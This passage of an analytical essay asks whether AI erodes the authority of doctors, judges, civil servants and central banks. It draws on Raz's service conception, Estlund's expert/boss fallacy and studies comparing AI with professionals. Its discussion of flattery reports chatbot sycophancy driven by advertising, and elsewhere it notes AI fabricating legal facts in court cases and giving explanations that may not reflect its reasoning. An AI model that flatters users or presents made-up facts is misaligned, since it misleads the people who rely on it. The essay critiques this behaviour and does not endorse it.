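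Raoult's case fits both views, because a chatbot that repeats the consensus and one that helps a layperson check an expert would both reject hydroxychloroquine. A better test would be a case where most of a profession is wrong and a few outsiders are right. If Page is right, laypeople with AI should discover the profession's error sooner than they used to, whereas if Williams is right, chatbots would probably keep them siding with the profession longer.

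### Who controls the chatbots

Page says the hopeful outcome requires that AI models serve each user's interests and that companies have little central influence over what the models tell people. Either condition may fail. Roper points out that a few companies own the leading models, much as a few owners used to control the press, and thinks these companies have no interest in speaking truth to power.

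The columnist Richard Hanania (2026) replies that partisan AI would not sell. Few people want to pay for something that misinforms them, he argues, and even committed conservatives buy what works. In 2021, conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" as a way to escape Big Tech censorship, but it was a rebranded Chinese phone that normally cost $119. Hanania adds that Musk tried to build an "anti-woke" chatbot and gave up after it imitated Nazi accounts.

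This is a good argument against crude propaganda, but a much weaker one against a slight slant. Customers notice a chatbot that praises Hitler, but they probably would not notice one that slightly favored its owner's industry unless they already knew the subject. The company would then have the same advantage over its users that Raoult had over an audience that could not check the studies. Users can compare several chatbots, but this helps only if the chatbots have different slants.

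Competition also does little where a government controls the models. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) identifies state control over AI development as one of the larger political risks, since a regime could build its preferred narratives into the technology. People's beliefs would still converge, but on what the regime wanted them to believe.

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier raises a deeper problem for Page. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he warns of "asymmetric understanding", in which AI systems learn how people think while people cannot understand or reliably predict the systems. If so, a layperson who uses AI to check an expert has replaced one source she cannot check with another. This may still be worthwhile if the AI is right more often, but she is still deferring to it.

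### Flattery and small effects

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The psychologists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect advertising to make it worse. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in more than $100 million a year at an annualized rate. A company that earns money from attention wants people to keep chatting, and people enjoy chatting with someone who agrees with them. Brady and Finkel also point out that the chatbots that reduced conspiracy beliefs were designed to challenge users, unlike the ones most people use.

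According to *From Arse to Elbow*, Williams accepts that sycophancy is a problem but still thinks chatbots will be more reliable than most people's usual sources of information. That is the right comparison, and Williams is probably correct about people who now rely on conspiracy podcasts. Matthews, who is less sure, suspects that serious flattery affects a minority of users after very long conversations but admits that it could be more common.

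People may also stop thinking for themselves. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes people who let an AI system form their beliefs for them. Even if their beliefs become more accurate, they are not better-informed laypeople in Page's sense. If many people rely on AI this way, mistakes could become hard to correct. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which people and models influence each other until alternative beliefs die out, which could leave a population agreeing on something false.

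All of this assumes that chatbots change many people's minds, which *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* doubts. Most people follow little political news and will probably continue to do so, and public opinion is hard to shift for long. Hanania cites a study of 1.67 million requests that X users made between February and September 2025 for Grok or its rival Perplexity to check a post. Republican-leaning accounts made more of these requests, although the answers went against Republican posts more often. Hanania finds this hopeful, but someone who tags Grok under an opponent's post may only be trying to win the argument, and the requests do not show whether anyone changed their mind.

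Williams may also overstate the damage social media has done, in which case chatbots have less to repair. In Britain, people who get most of their political news from social media trust Parliament and the courts less, according to NatCen's *New research shows limited evidence that social media polarises public opinion* (2025). But NatCen also found that fears about polarisation in general seem exaggerated. Distrustful people may also prefer social media, and a chatbot would not remove the reasons for their distrust.

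Small effects on political opinion are a bigger problem for Williams's argument than for Page's, because people who ignore the news still get ill, receive tax demands and fall out with their landlords. They then have a strong reason to ask a chatbot whether the professional they are dealing with is right.

### Following expert opinion without respecting experts

Even if Williams is right that chatbots persuade the public to accept expert opinion, the experts may get no credit for it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that users think they are dealing with a machine and lose sight of the many authors whose work its answers draw on.

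Hanania unintentionally gives an example. When fluid was dripping from the car, Hanania sent a photograph to ChatGPT, which correctly identified the air conditioning as the source. Hanania later told a mechanic how wonderful AI was and could not believe that the mechanic was not using it. Hanania came to think less of the mechanic, although ChatGPT's answer presumably drew on the knowledge of people in the same trade.

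Williams's own explanation of why chatbots persuade people makes this seem more likely. If people accept expert opinion from a chatbot because no expert is talking down to them, they can come to agree with doctors about vaccines without liking doctors any better. Their beliefs would improve while their deference to doctors kept falling.

For some purposes this would not matter. A parent who has her child vaccinated on a chatbot's advice protects the child as well as one who trusts the family doctor. It matters more when an institution needs people to accept a decision that goes against them. A chatbot might persuade a man who has lost custody of his children that the judge applied the law correctly, but he could also ask it for grounds to appeal, and it would probably find some.

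Chatbots also depend on experts for new knowledge. ChatGPT could give Page a clear answer about hydroxychloroquine only because doctors and researchers had run proper trials with public money and willing patients. If people come to think the chatbot worked out the answer, it may be harder to fund the next trial and recruit patients.

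## The case that authority never rested on knowing more

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the father who lost custody that the judge misread the law. Suppose too that chatbots misread the law less often than judges do. Most people would still say that he has to obey the custody order until a higher court overturns it. If they are right, judges' right to be obeyed does not come from knowing more law than anyone else, and a chatbot does not gain that right by knowing more law than judges.

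Joseph Raz's theory counts against this view, because it makes the right to command depend on how well people do by obeying. The dispute is about normative legitimacy, so settling it would show whether AI gives people a good reason to stop obeying, but not whether they will stop.

### Raz's service conception

Raz, a legal philosopher, held that authorities exist to serve the people they command by helping them do what they already have good reason to do. Hershovitz explains the three claims that make up this "service conception" in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003).

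Under the normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons that apply to you by obeying her than by deciding for yourself. In Hershovitz's example, Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine. He will choose the right medicine more often by listening to his doctor, Eboo, so Eboo has authority over him about medicine. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor himself, so his mother, who likes to hand out folk remedies, has no such authority over him.

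Under the dependence thesis, authorities should base their commands on reasons that already apply to the people they command. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) gives the example of an arbitrator, who should decide a dispute between two people on the reasons that already bear on it.

Under the pre-emption thesis, the arbitrator's ruling then replaces those reasons. Someone who asks you to help carry her shopping expects you to weigh the request against your other plans, whereas someone with the authority to order you to do it expects you to stop weighing. The losing party may still think the arbitrator was wrong, but should not act on that opinion. Raz compared this to the legal rule that nobody can sue again over a matter a court has finally decided, and he allowed that a clearly mistaken order may not be binding.

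### A benefits claim under Raz's test

In the imaginary benefits office described earlier, officials got 1,100 of 10,000 claims wrong and the AI got 580 wrong. Suppose claimants who worked out their own entitlement from the regulations would get 3,000 wrong. A claimant has reason to take the money she is entitled to and no more. She is more likely to get the right amount by accepting the officials' decision than by relying on her own reading, so the officials pass Raz's main test, and the AI passes it by a wider margin.

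Officials can also fail the test because of AI even if they are as accurate as before. Raz compares obeying an authority with what people would do without it. A claimant with the same AI on her phone would be wrong about 6 times in 100, while the officials would still be wrong 11 times in 100. If consulting the AI counts as deciding for herself, she has as little reason to obey the officials as Dave has to obey his mother.

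The officials could make two replies that don't depend on knowing more. The first is that they are less biased. Hershovitz points out that Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave were the better doctor, because Dave may be too worried about his own illness to judge it without bias. A claimant may likewise forget to mention her savings when she questions the chatbot. The second is that the office solves a coordination problem. Somebody has to choose which side of the road a country drives on, though it hardly matters which, and a body that can make everyone keep to its choice has authority without any special expertise. A benefits budget similarly needs one body to settle who gets what. But an office that ran on AI could be just as impartial and final, so these replies justify the office's authority but not that of its trained staff.

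The dependence thesis may be harder for the AI to satisfy. If the AI predicts from a claimant's postcode that she is ineligible, it may usually be right, but her postcode is no reason for or against paying her. A system that applied the regulations to the facts of her case would avoid this problem.

Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, also set an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for yourself. Raz thought a government should not choose people's careers or friends for them, even if it would choose better than they do. The benefits claim meets this condition easily, because few people value calculating their own entitlement. The condition would be harder to meet if the AI also told the claimant which trade to retrain for.

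The independence condition, however, does not favor human officials over machines. The claimant does not decide her own case either way, so she gives up no more independence to a machine than to an official. Any objection to the machine must therefore have another basis. Placani (2021) notes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz left room for this, since other moral considerations may matter even when an authority meets both conditions.

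### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls inferring a right to rule from greater knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." He answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must have another source, and Estlund thinks expertise alone is not enough.

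Suppose one religion is true and its priests know which laws God wants. If knowledge gave a right to rule, the priests would have a right to rule everyone whose disbelief in their religion is an honest mistake. Estlund concludes that a justification of political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. This standard excludes the objections of people who think their race should rule others, but many mistaken points of view still qualify.

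Degrees do not meet this requirement. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund argued that reasonable citizens can doubt whether college graduates or economists know best, so the fact that such people made a decision cannot justify enforcing it on everyone. Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". This is a good reply to the view that numbers alone give majorities the right to rule, which Estlund does not hold. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he accepted that majorities boss people too and need a justification as much as experts do.

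Estlund's justification of democratic authority depends partly on accuracy. If only fairness mattered, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin, since everyone would have equal (zero) influence on the result. A jailer must carry out a properly reached jury verdict, and a would-be vigilante must respect it, even when it is wrong. They would have no such duty if trials were no better than chance at identifying the guilty. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way. He admits that more accurate procedures may exist, but they would have to be acceptable to all qualified points of view before they could replace democracy.

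AI might meet that requirement for some tasks. No reasonable person objects to a calculator adding up a tax bill, and after years of published results, perhaps no reasonable person would doubt that AI assesses benefits claims better than officials do. Estlund's objection would then be much weaker for benefits claims, but not for prison sentences, because people disagree about what counts as better sentencing.

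*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the book, argues that Estlund's argument does not block every case for rule by experts. It suggests that greater expertise still need not bring greater authority, because the choice of who decides may affect which options are available. Suppose landowners will negotiate over flood defences with an elected council but not with an AI. The council can choose among plans worth up to 9 points out of 10 and picks one worth 7. The AI picks the best plan available to it, which is worth only 6. The residents are better off with the less expert decision-maker. This argument depends on how people react to AI, so it would fail wherever landowners were equally willing to negotiate with one.

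Kenneth Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007) argues against Raz's test by imagining an adviser who is never wrong about morality. If the adviser tells you to keep a promise, you must keep it, but you already had to, and nobody may punish you merely for disobeying the adviser. Himma also argues that a real wrong does not entitle everyone to punish it. If your neighbour's child steals from you, punishment is normally up to the parents. In the same way, an AI that calculated every tax bill perfectly would have no right to seize a house.

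Himma then compares two imaginary countries. In Coercia, officials make only laws that reason requires, but they regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. In Consentia, officials are no wiser than anyone else, but they listen to voters, who elect them and can remove them. If passing Raz's test is sufficient for legitimacy, Coercia's government is legitimate, while the test leaves open whether Consentia's is. Himma takes this as a reason to reject the test.

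The comparison is less telling for AI, because much of its force comes from the racism. A machine that made perfect laws need not despise anybody, and some people might choose to live under it. Himma would still object if the machine gave citizens no way to raise grievances, however reliable it was. That objection will not persuade someone who cares only about good laws, and the example of Coercia gives them no further reason to accept it.

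Hershovitz argues that we don't care how a doctor or a guitar teacher gained her expertise, provided she has it, but we do care how a government reaches its decisions. Letting people take part in making the laws gives them some control over their lives and treats them as equals. People without a voice may become alienated or resigned, even if they get good laws. Hershovitz concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right". A defender of Raz might say that these reasons already apply to citizens, so democracies satisfy the normal justification thesis after all. Hershovitz replies that a test stretched to accept every true theory of legitimacy would be empty.

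Raz partly agreed. He thought that taking part has value in itself and can justify accepting somewhat worse decisions, but that democracy's legitimacy still depends on making sound ones. Hershovitz would accept worse decisions than Raz would, but thought a fair procedure that kept producing disasters could lose its claim to obedience.

These arguments support the authority of parliaments more strongly than that of the officials who decide benefit claims. Claimants don't vote on their own claims, and if parliament writes the rules and chooses a machine to apply them, citizens have decided together just as much as when officials apply them. But when the rules leave something open, such as what counts as "suitable work", the officials who settle it answer to ministers whom voters can remove. An AI would be accountable in the same way only if ministers could see and change how it settled such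 questions.

Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, argues that when someone obeys a binding command, responsibility passes to the person who gave it. A bailiff who evicts a family on a judge's order can say the judge is responsible. If the order comes from an AI, it matters who controls the AI. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests that people who effectively control a system hold the power it exercises, but that a system may hold power itself if it learns its own rules and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for them to control. The bailiff might then be passing responsibility to something that cannot bear it.

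### Knowing that an authority qualifies

Raz also required that people be able to know, through reasonable inquiry, that an authority meets the conditions. Otherwise, Raz thought, their belief in the authority would be haphazard.

Placani argues that Raz's conditions cannot provide this knowledge. Suppose a claimant learns that she will do better by treating the AI's decisions as binding. Placani says this gives her a reason to act as if the AI were a legitimate authority, but not a reason to believe that it is one, much as a scientist may work with a theory without believing it. Raz could reply that an authority's legitimacy largely consists in people doing better by obeying it, so the claimant has already learned most of what there is to know about whether the AI is legitimate.

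Placani's other two points are harder to answer. Sometimes people cannot compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves, as when an AI recommends that an old man move from his home into care. It can also be unclear what would count as a better decision. The old man might be safer in care and happier at home, and he could not tell from the AI's past successes whether it had improved on his own judgement.

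Opaque systems make the problem worse because a claimant who cannot follow the AI's reasoning has to judge it by its record, which can be good overall but bad for people like her. But she cannot observe an official's thinking directly either, so she relies on the official's diploma, which on Raz's theory is evidence of authority and not its source. An independently checked error rate could be better evidence than a diploma. But if the AI's owner kept the error rate secret and claimants had no other way to find out how reliable the AI was, it would have no authority over them on Raz's terms, even if it never made a mistake.

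*Authority and Expertise* raises a similar worry about whole societies. If citizens find it as hard to follow an expert reliably as to judge the question themselves, they gain nothing by obeying the expert. If they have reason to follow different experts, no expert has authority over all of them. Chatbots might reduce the second problem, since the leading ones often give similar answers, but citizens would still need good reason to trust them.

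### Replacing your own judgement or adding to it

A patient does not have to obey a diagnosis, so her main question is what to believe. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses two answers. On the pre-emption view, a reliable AI's conclusion should replace her own reasons, as an arbitrator's ruling does. On the total evidence view, which Lange defends, she should give the AI's conclusion heavy weight alongside her own reasons.

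The pre-emption view rests on a track-record argument: if the AI is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate. Lange thinks this neglects what you may know that the AI does not. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients. For 90 of them, she and the AI have the same information, and the AI gets 87 diagnoses right while she gets 72. For the other 10, she knows something the AI does not, such as that the patient has stopped taking his tablets, and she gets 8 right while the AI gets 5. She would therefore be most accurate if she deferred to the AI on the 90 and relied on her own judgment for the 10.

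| What the doctor does | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Relies on her own judgement throughout | 80 |
| Follows the AI throughout | 92 |
| Follows the AI except in the 10 cases where she knows more | 95 |
| Follows the AI except in those 10 cases and 20 others where she wrongly thinks she knows more | Just under 92 |

The doctor does much better by following the AI than by relying on her own judgement, and using her extra knowledge adds a smaller improvement. The last row assumes that the 20 other cases are typical of the 90. If she overrides the AI too readily, she loses all the benefit of her extra knowledge. The total evidence view is therefore right for a doctor who can tell when she knows more, but a doctor who cannot would do at least as well by always following the AI.

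Lange's rule is to defer to the AI by default, except when the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or you have reasons that it plausibly did not consider. In the last case, you can also give the AI the missing information and ask again. If it uses that information well, the two views will usually lead to the same diagnosis.

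Lange also worries that an AI's success will make it look infallible, and that a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning may get no reasons from the AI. The second worry applies more to a scanner that returns only a verdict than to a chatbot that explains itself, although the chatbot's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Lange hopes that doctors who keep checking for exceptions will keep their skills, but that would take time and practice, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that they would get enough.

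Himma takes a similar view of action. People can usually get the benefit of good advice by giving it great weight, without surrendering their judgement, as cancer patients do when they check their doctor's recommendations against recent research. Himma makes an exception when the adviser is known to be infallible, or when a person judges so poorly that second-guessing the advice would do harm. As AI improves, more people will fall under this exception, at least on technical questions. *Against Deference to Authority* extends the case against full surrender to the state, arguing that a habit of automatic obedience, which people can break for good reason, would lead to better results than Raz's pre-emption.

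### From the clinic to the courtroom

Of the professions compared earlier, doctors are the most exposed, because their authority is mostly over what patients should believe. Once a patient has good evidence that an AI diagnoses better, she has no reason to prefer her doctor's opinion where the two have the same information, although the doctor may know things about her that the AI does not. Estlund's arguments do not help doctors, because doctors do not claim a right to command.

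As Weber held, civil servants' right to decide comes from rules. If a claimant's AI judges her case better than the official did, she may have grounds for an appeal, but that does not cancel the decision. For the same reason, an office could keep its authority if the legislature gave its officials' work to a machine.

A central bank's decisions are also binding, and commercial banks cannot replace the official interest rate with one an AI recommends. But central banks depend on good results for their authority. If an AI set interest rates better, that would be a reason to rewrite the bank's mandate, though not to let the AI choose between lower inflation and lower unemployment.

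Pre-emption matters most in court, because a judgment is supposed to end the dispute. If each side could act on its own chatbot's opinion of the judgment, the dispute would continue, however good the chatbots were. In practice, whether losing parties accept a judgment as final may depend more on how fairly they think the court treated them than on any theory of authority. But on Estlund's account, verdicts bind partly because trials are a good way of finding the truth. If all reasonable people came to agree that AI would convict far fewer innocent defendants, courts that refused to use it would be hard to defend. The father would still have to obey the custody order, but he would have a strong case for changing how judges make future ones.

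## On what measures AI beats professionals

Raz's test and Estlund's point about verdicts both depend on accuracy, as does the first of the five steps, the claim that AI does the professionals' work better on a measure that matters. How AI compares with professionals varies greatly by task. It is far better than general doctors at diagnosing difficult written cases and better than federal judges at applying a technical legal doctrine, but it does little better than chance at picking the better of two research proposals.

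### Diagnosis

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), a system that diagnoses patients step by step, which the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system named the expected disease in 83 per cent of very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors with textbooks and online references did so in 36 per cent, and doctors without them in 22 per cent. On more typical emergency department cases the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

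*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which used 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The journal picks its cases partly because they are difficult. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with a fever and failing lungs. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A separate language model has the full file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

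MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, attributed the symptoms to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The same model inside MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and the model reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

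The grading is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 percentage points, even though Microsoft built the system, the test and the grader. Microsoft doctors regraded 112 diagnoses from the earlier version, half made by the AI and half by people, and disagreed with the grader on five. In four of those, they thought it had been too harsh.

The choice of doctors to compare the AI with matters more. The 21 doctors in the earlier version were all generalists, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. The 2026 study did not include specialist teams either, according to EconoTimes. The lone generalist seems the fairer comparison for someone who would otherwise wait months to see a specialist, but it overstates the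 AI's advantage for a patient already in a teaching hospital.

All the patients in the 304 hard cases were ill, so the evaluation could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 tired people visit their doctors and ten of them have a serious disease. The doctors find six of the ten and send 50 healthy people for invasive tests. An AI finds nine and sends 200 healthy people. An evaluation that included only the ten sick patients would score the AI at 90 per cent and the doctors at 60 per cent, but would leave out the 150 additional healthy people the AI sent for invasive tests.

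AI's lead is smaller in studies closer to ordinary practice. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67 per cent of emergency cases, against 55 per cent for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out that the model worked from text alone, while doctors also have to take in images, sounds and patients' behaviour. Another study, summarised in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), found language models accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. MAI-DxO's running list may partly remedy that weakness.

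Diagnosis is also only part of caring for a patient, and Microsoft's simulations measured neither the quality of treatment nor patient outcomes. The company plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them independently, but it has not given a start date. Step 1 therefore holds for diagnosis from a written record, by a wide margin compared with a generalist working alone. For patient care, it is still only a reasonable guess.

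### Following the law

The legal evidence comes mainly from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran. In an early experiment, *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment, while the judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent.

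Their *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a different experiment that the law professors Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, a driver gives a friend a lift, they crash, and the injured passenger sues. The judge must first decide which state's law applies, a question lawyers call choice of law. The answer can be worth a lot of money if, say, one state caps damages and another doesn't.

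According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment varied the location of the accident, how much sympathy the parties deserved, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might be "use the law of the place where the accident happened", while a standard such as "use the law of the state with the closest connection to the case" leaves more to the judge. Each feature had two versions, which made eight cases, with about eight judges for each.

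GPT-5 followed the law every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Where only two states' laws could apply, choosing between them at random would do about as well as the judges.

The researchers counted a judge's decision as an error when it departed from the result that, in their reading, legal doctrine required. They did not score whether the result was fair to the passenger. Departing from a rule is hard to excuse, but a judge who departs from a standard may only have weighed the connections differently. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Eric Posner gave in April 2026, describes the judges' outcomes as inconsistent and their factual or legal errors as occasional. So the 48 per cent probably includes some plain blunders and many judgment calls that the researchers counted as wrong.

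Posner doubts that GPT-5's score would make it a good judge. Law students are rigid too, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks experienced judges use judgement and a sense of context that published opinions leave out, so AI trained on those opinions learns the official story of how judges decide rather than the real one. He also objects that an AI system can't reliably explain its decisions, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced them.

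That last objection is hard to reconcile with the one before it. If judges' opinions give only an official account, then judges' stated reasons aren't reliable guides to their decisions either. And departing from the rules counts in the judges' favour only if it leads to better results. In the war-crimes case, judges went easier on a defendant they found sympathetic, so a defendant with a good legal argument but an unpleasant manner would have been safer with GPT-4o.

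In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) welcomes the prospect that worries Posner. Textualists hold that judges should apply the words of a statute and leave policy to the legislature. Kieffaber argues that textualists therefore cannot consistently object to a machine that does this better than people. In his imaginary country of 2030, elected legislators write the laws and a state-run model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also use the model to find out in advance whether something they plan to do is legal, a service that American federal courts do not offer.

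Two sets of critics think that even a perfect score would not show that AI can interpret law. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, examined earlier experiments in which lawyers and judges asked chatbots what legal texts mean. They found that small changes to a prompt could flip the answer. They also doubt that the experiments measured the right thing. Asking a huge number of people how hot the sun is, they point out, precisely measures what people believe but is a poor way to measure the sun's temperature. GPT-5's consistency across the choice-of-law cases partly answers the first objection, at least for a question with a clear doctrine behind it, but does not address the second.

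Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, supposes that an AI could predict a good judge's opinion word for word. A court orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If the AI produced the opinion, the true answer is that patterns in other texts made this result likely, which gives Tom no reason to pay. By contrast, a machine could take over an economist's market forecasting without loss, because nobody expects a forecast to justify anything. One reply is that Tom can read the AI's written opinion and judge whether its legal grounds are sound, whatever process produced them. I find that reply fairly strong for Tom's ten shillings and weaker for a prison sentence. Either way, test scores can't settle the dispute, since the argument already assumes that the AI predicts the opinion perfectly.

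### Casework and forecasts

Much government casework resembles the choice-of-law problem, in that a clerk applies regulations to a file to decide, for example, who gets a pension or a building permit. An agency can test an AI by taking 1,000 decided files, having senior officials decide them afresh, and counting how often the AI and the original clerk each matched the senior officials' decisions. The result for federal judges suggests that the clerks may not score well.

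The experiments in medicine and law gave the AI unusually reliable facts. The legal experiment used a crash case with settled facts, and in Microsoft's test the model holding the patient's file never misstated or omitted anything it was asked for. People applying for benefits sometimes lie or forget, leaving out a savings account or giving the wrong date for a house move, and an experienced official may notice that something is missing. A system that scores 95 per cent on complete files could do noticeably worse with real applicants, and an agency would have to test it with them to know.

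Forecasting is even easier to score, because the outcome eventually becomes known. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. For example, a finance ministry's economist might give a 60 per cent chance that inflation will pass 3 per cent, while an AI gives 90 per cent. If inflation passes 3 per cent, the economist scores 0.16 and the AI scores 0.01. If it doesn't, the economist scores 0.36 and the AI scores 0.81. One forecast shows very little, but over several hundred the better forecaster usually has the lower average score. A government that published its forecasts next to an AI's would find out within a few years which were more accurate.

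The forecasts that matter most to a decision are harder to check than ordinary ones. A central bank wants to know what will happen if it raises interest rates and what will happen if it doesn't, but it can only do one, so nobody learns how accurate the other forecast was. An AI with an excellent record on ordinary forecasts would probably be better at these too, but its record doesn't directly show that.

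### Choosing between proposals

Much policy work happens before any forecast can be scored, when somebody has to choose which of several plausible ideas deserves money and staff. The closest tests of this kind of choice come from AI research, where scientists have tried to measure what they call "taste", the ability to judge which research is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final set kept only judgements they felt strongly about. People agreed with the resulting preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs gives 50 per cent on average and quite often scores between 40 and 60, so this was barely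 better than chance.

In *TASTE*, the correct answer is whichever of two ideas experienced researchers prefer before anyone has tried either. A model could score badly because its judgement is poor or because its judgement differs from theirs. Even a score of 90 per cent would show only that the model predicts researchers' preferences better than another researcher can.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) helps somewhat to distinguish poor judgement from different judgement. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and these were compared with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the same topics and methods as the humans but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing their source, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success, and those with ideas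 that no human paper shared did worst.

This suggests that the models' unusual ideas were mostly weak rather than good but overlooked. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experts were guessing which ideas would succeed and may underrate unfamiliar ones. Still, I would bet that the gap in judgement is partly real as of late 2026.

A ministry choosing between two schemes to reduce truancy, like the researchers in *TASTE*, must pick before it knows the results. If it can first try both in a few towns, it will learn which one works and whether its officials or an AI had picked the better one. Governments that run more pilots will therefore probably make better policy, and will find out sooner if an AI's judgement has become better than their officials'.

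### Who chooses the measure

Every score in this section depends on someone's decision about what counts as right. Microsoft used the published diagnosis, Posner and Saran used legal doctrine, and Baig et al. used the preferences of experienced colleagues. The published diagnosis is the least controversial of these standards, and AI's lead on it is also the easiest to believe.

Whether AI beats professionals can depend on the measure. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants awaiting trial, judges jail 40 and release 60, of whom 12 commit another crime. An AI jails 50 and releases 50, of whom five do. The AI does better at preventing crime, but the judges let more unconvicted people stay free. A justice minister who says the AI "outperforms" judges is therefore putting safety ahead of liberty.

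Even on narrower legal tasks, the people best placed to test AI may not be the ones the public would pick. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes work by the law professor Neel Guha and colleagues on why outsiders know so little about how often legal AI makes mistakes. Good tests are expensive and the documents are confidential, so testing falls to developers and law firms with their own incentives, or to academics and public bodies with their own limits. Courts have seen more than 1,700 cases with facts, precedents or laws that AI made up.

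Guha and colleagues suggest that, where there is enough money, a neutral public body should run the tests, as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology already does for facial recognition. Where money is short, they would focus the tests on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, in which people without lawyers are likely to ask a chatbot. A public tester could tell the father from the custody case how often chatbots misstate the law on appeals, but not how often they recommend the right home for a child, because parents, judges and social workers don't agree on which home is right.

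### Which parts of each job this protects

Judges and policymakers have the most authority where there is no agreed answer. People need a judge to set a sentence mainly because reasonable people would choose different ones.

| | What a test can score | What has no agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Naming the disease; predicting how a treatment will turn out | How much pain or risk a longer life is worth |
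| Judges | Choice of law, deadlines, the meaning of clear statutes | The length of a sentence; what counts as reasonable; a child's best interests |
| Civil servants | Eligibility under detailed regulations | Discretion in cases that the regulations did not foresee |
| Central banks and policy bodies | Forecasts of prices and jobs | How much unemployment to accept for lower inflation |

Doctors get the least protection from the right-hand column because the choice listed there for medicine belongs to the patient, whereas judges and central bankers have the right to make the choices listed for them.

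How long professionals stay protected depends on why AI has not yet been shown to outperform them. Sometimes the evidence takes years, as when courts must wait to see whether a released prisoner reoffends. Testing AI on old files wouldn't shorten the wait much, because nobody knows what the people judges kept in prison would have done outside. This might protect judges for five or ten years on questions of risk. Officials who are protected only because AI still picks weak policy ideas could lose that protection sooner, because a newer model may pick better ones and a few pilot schemes would show it.

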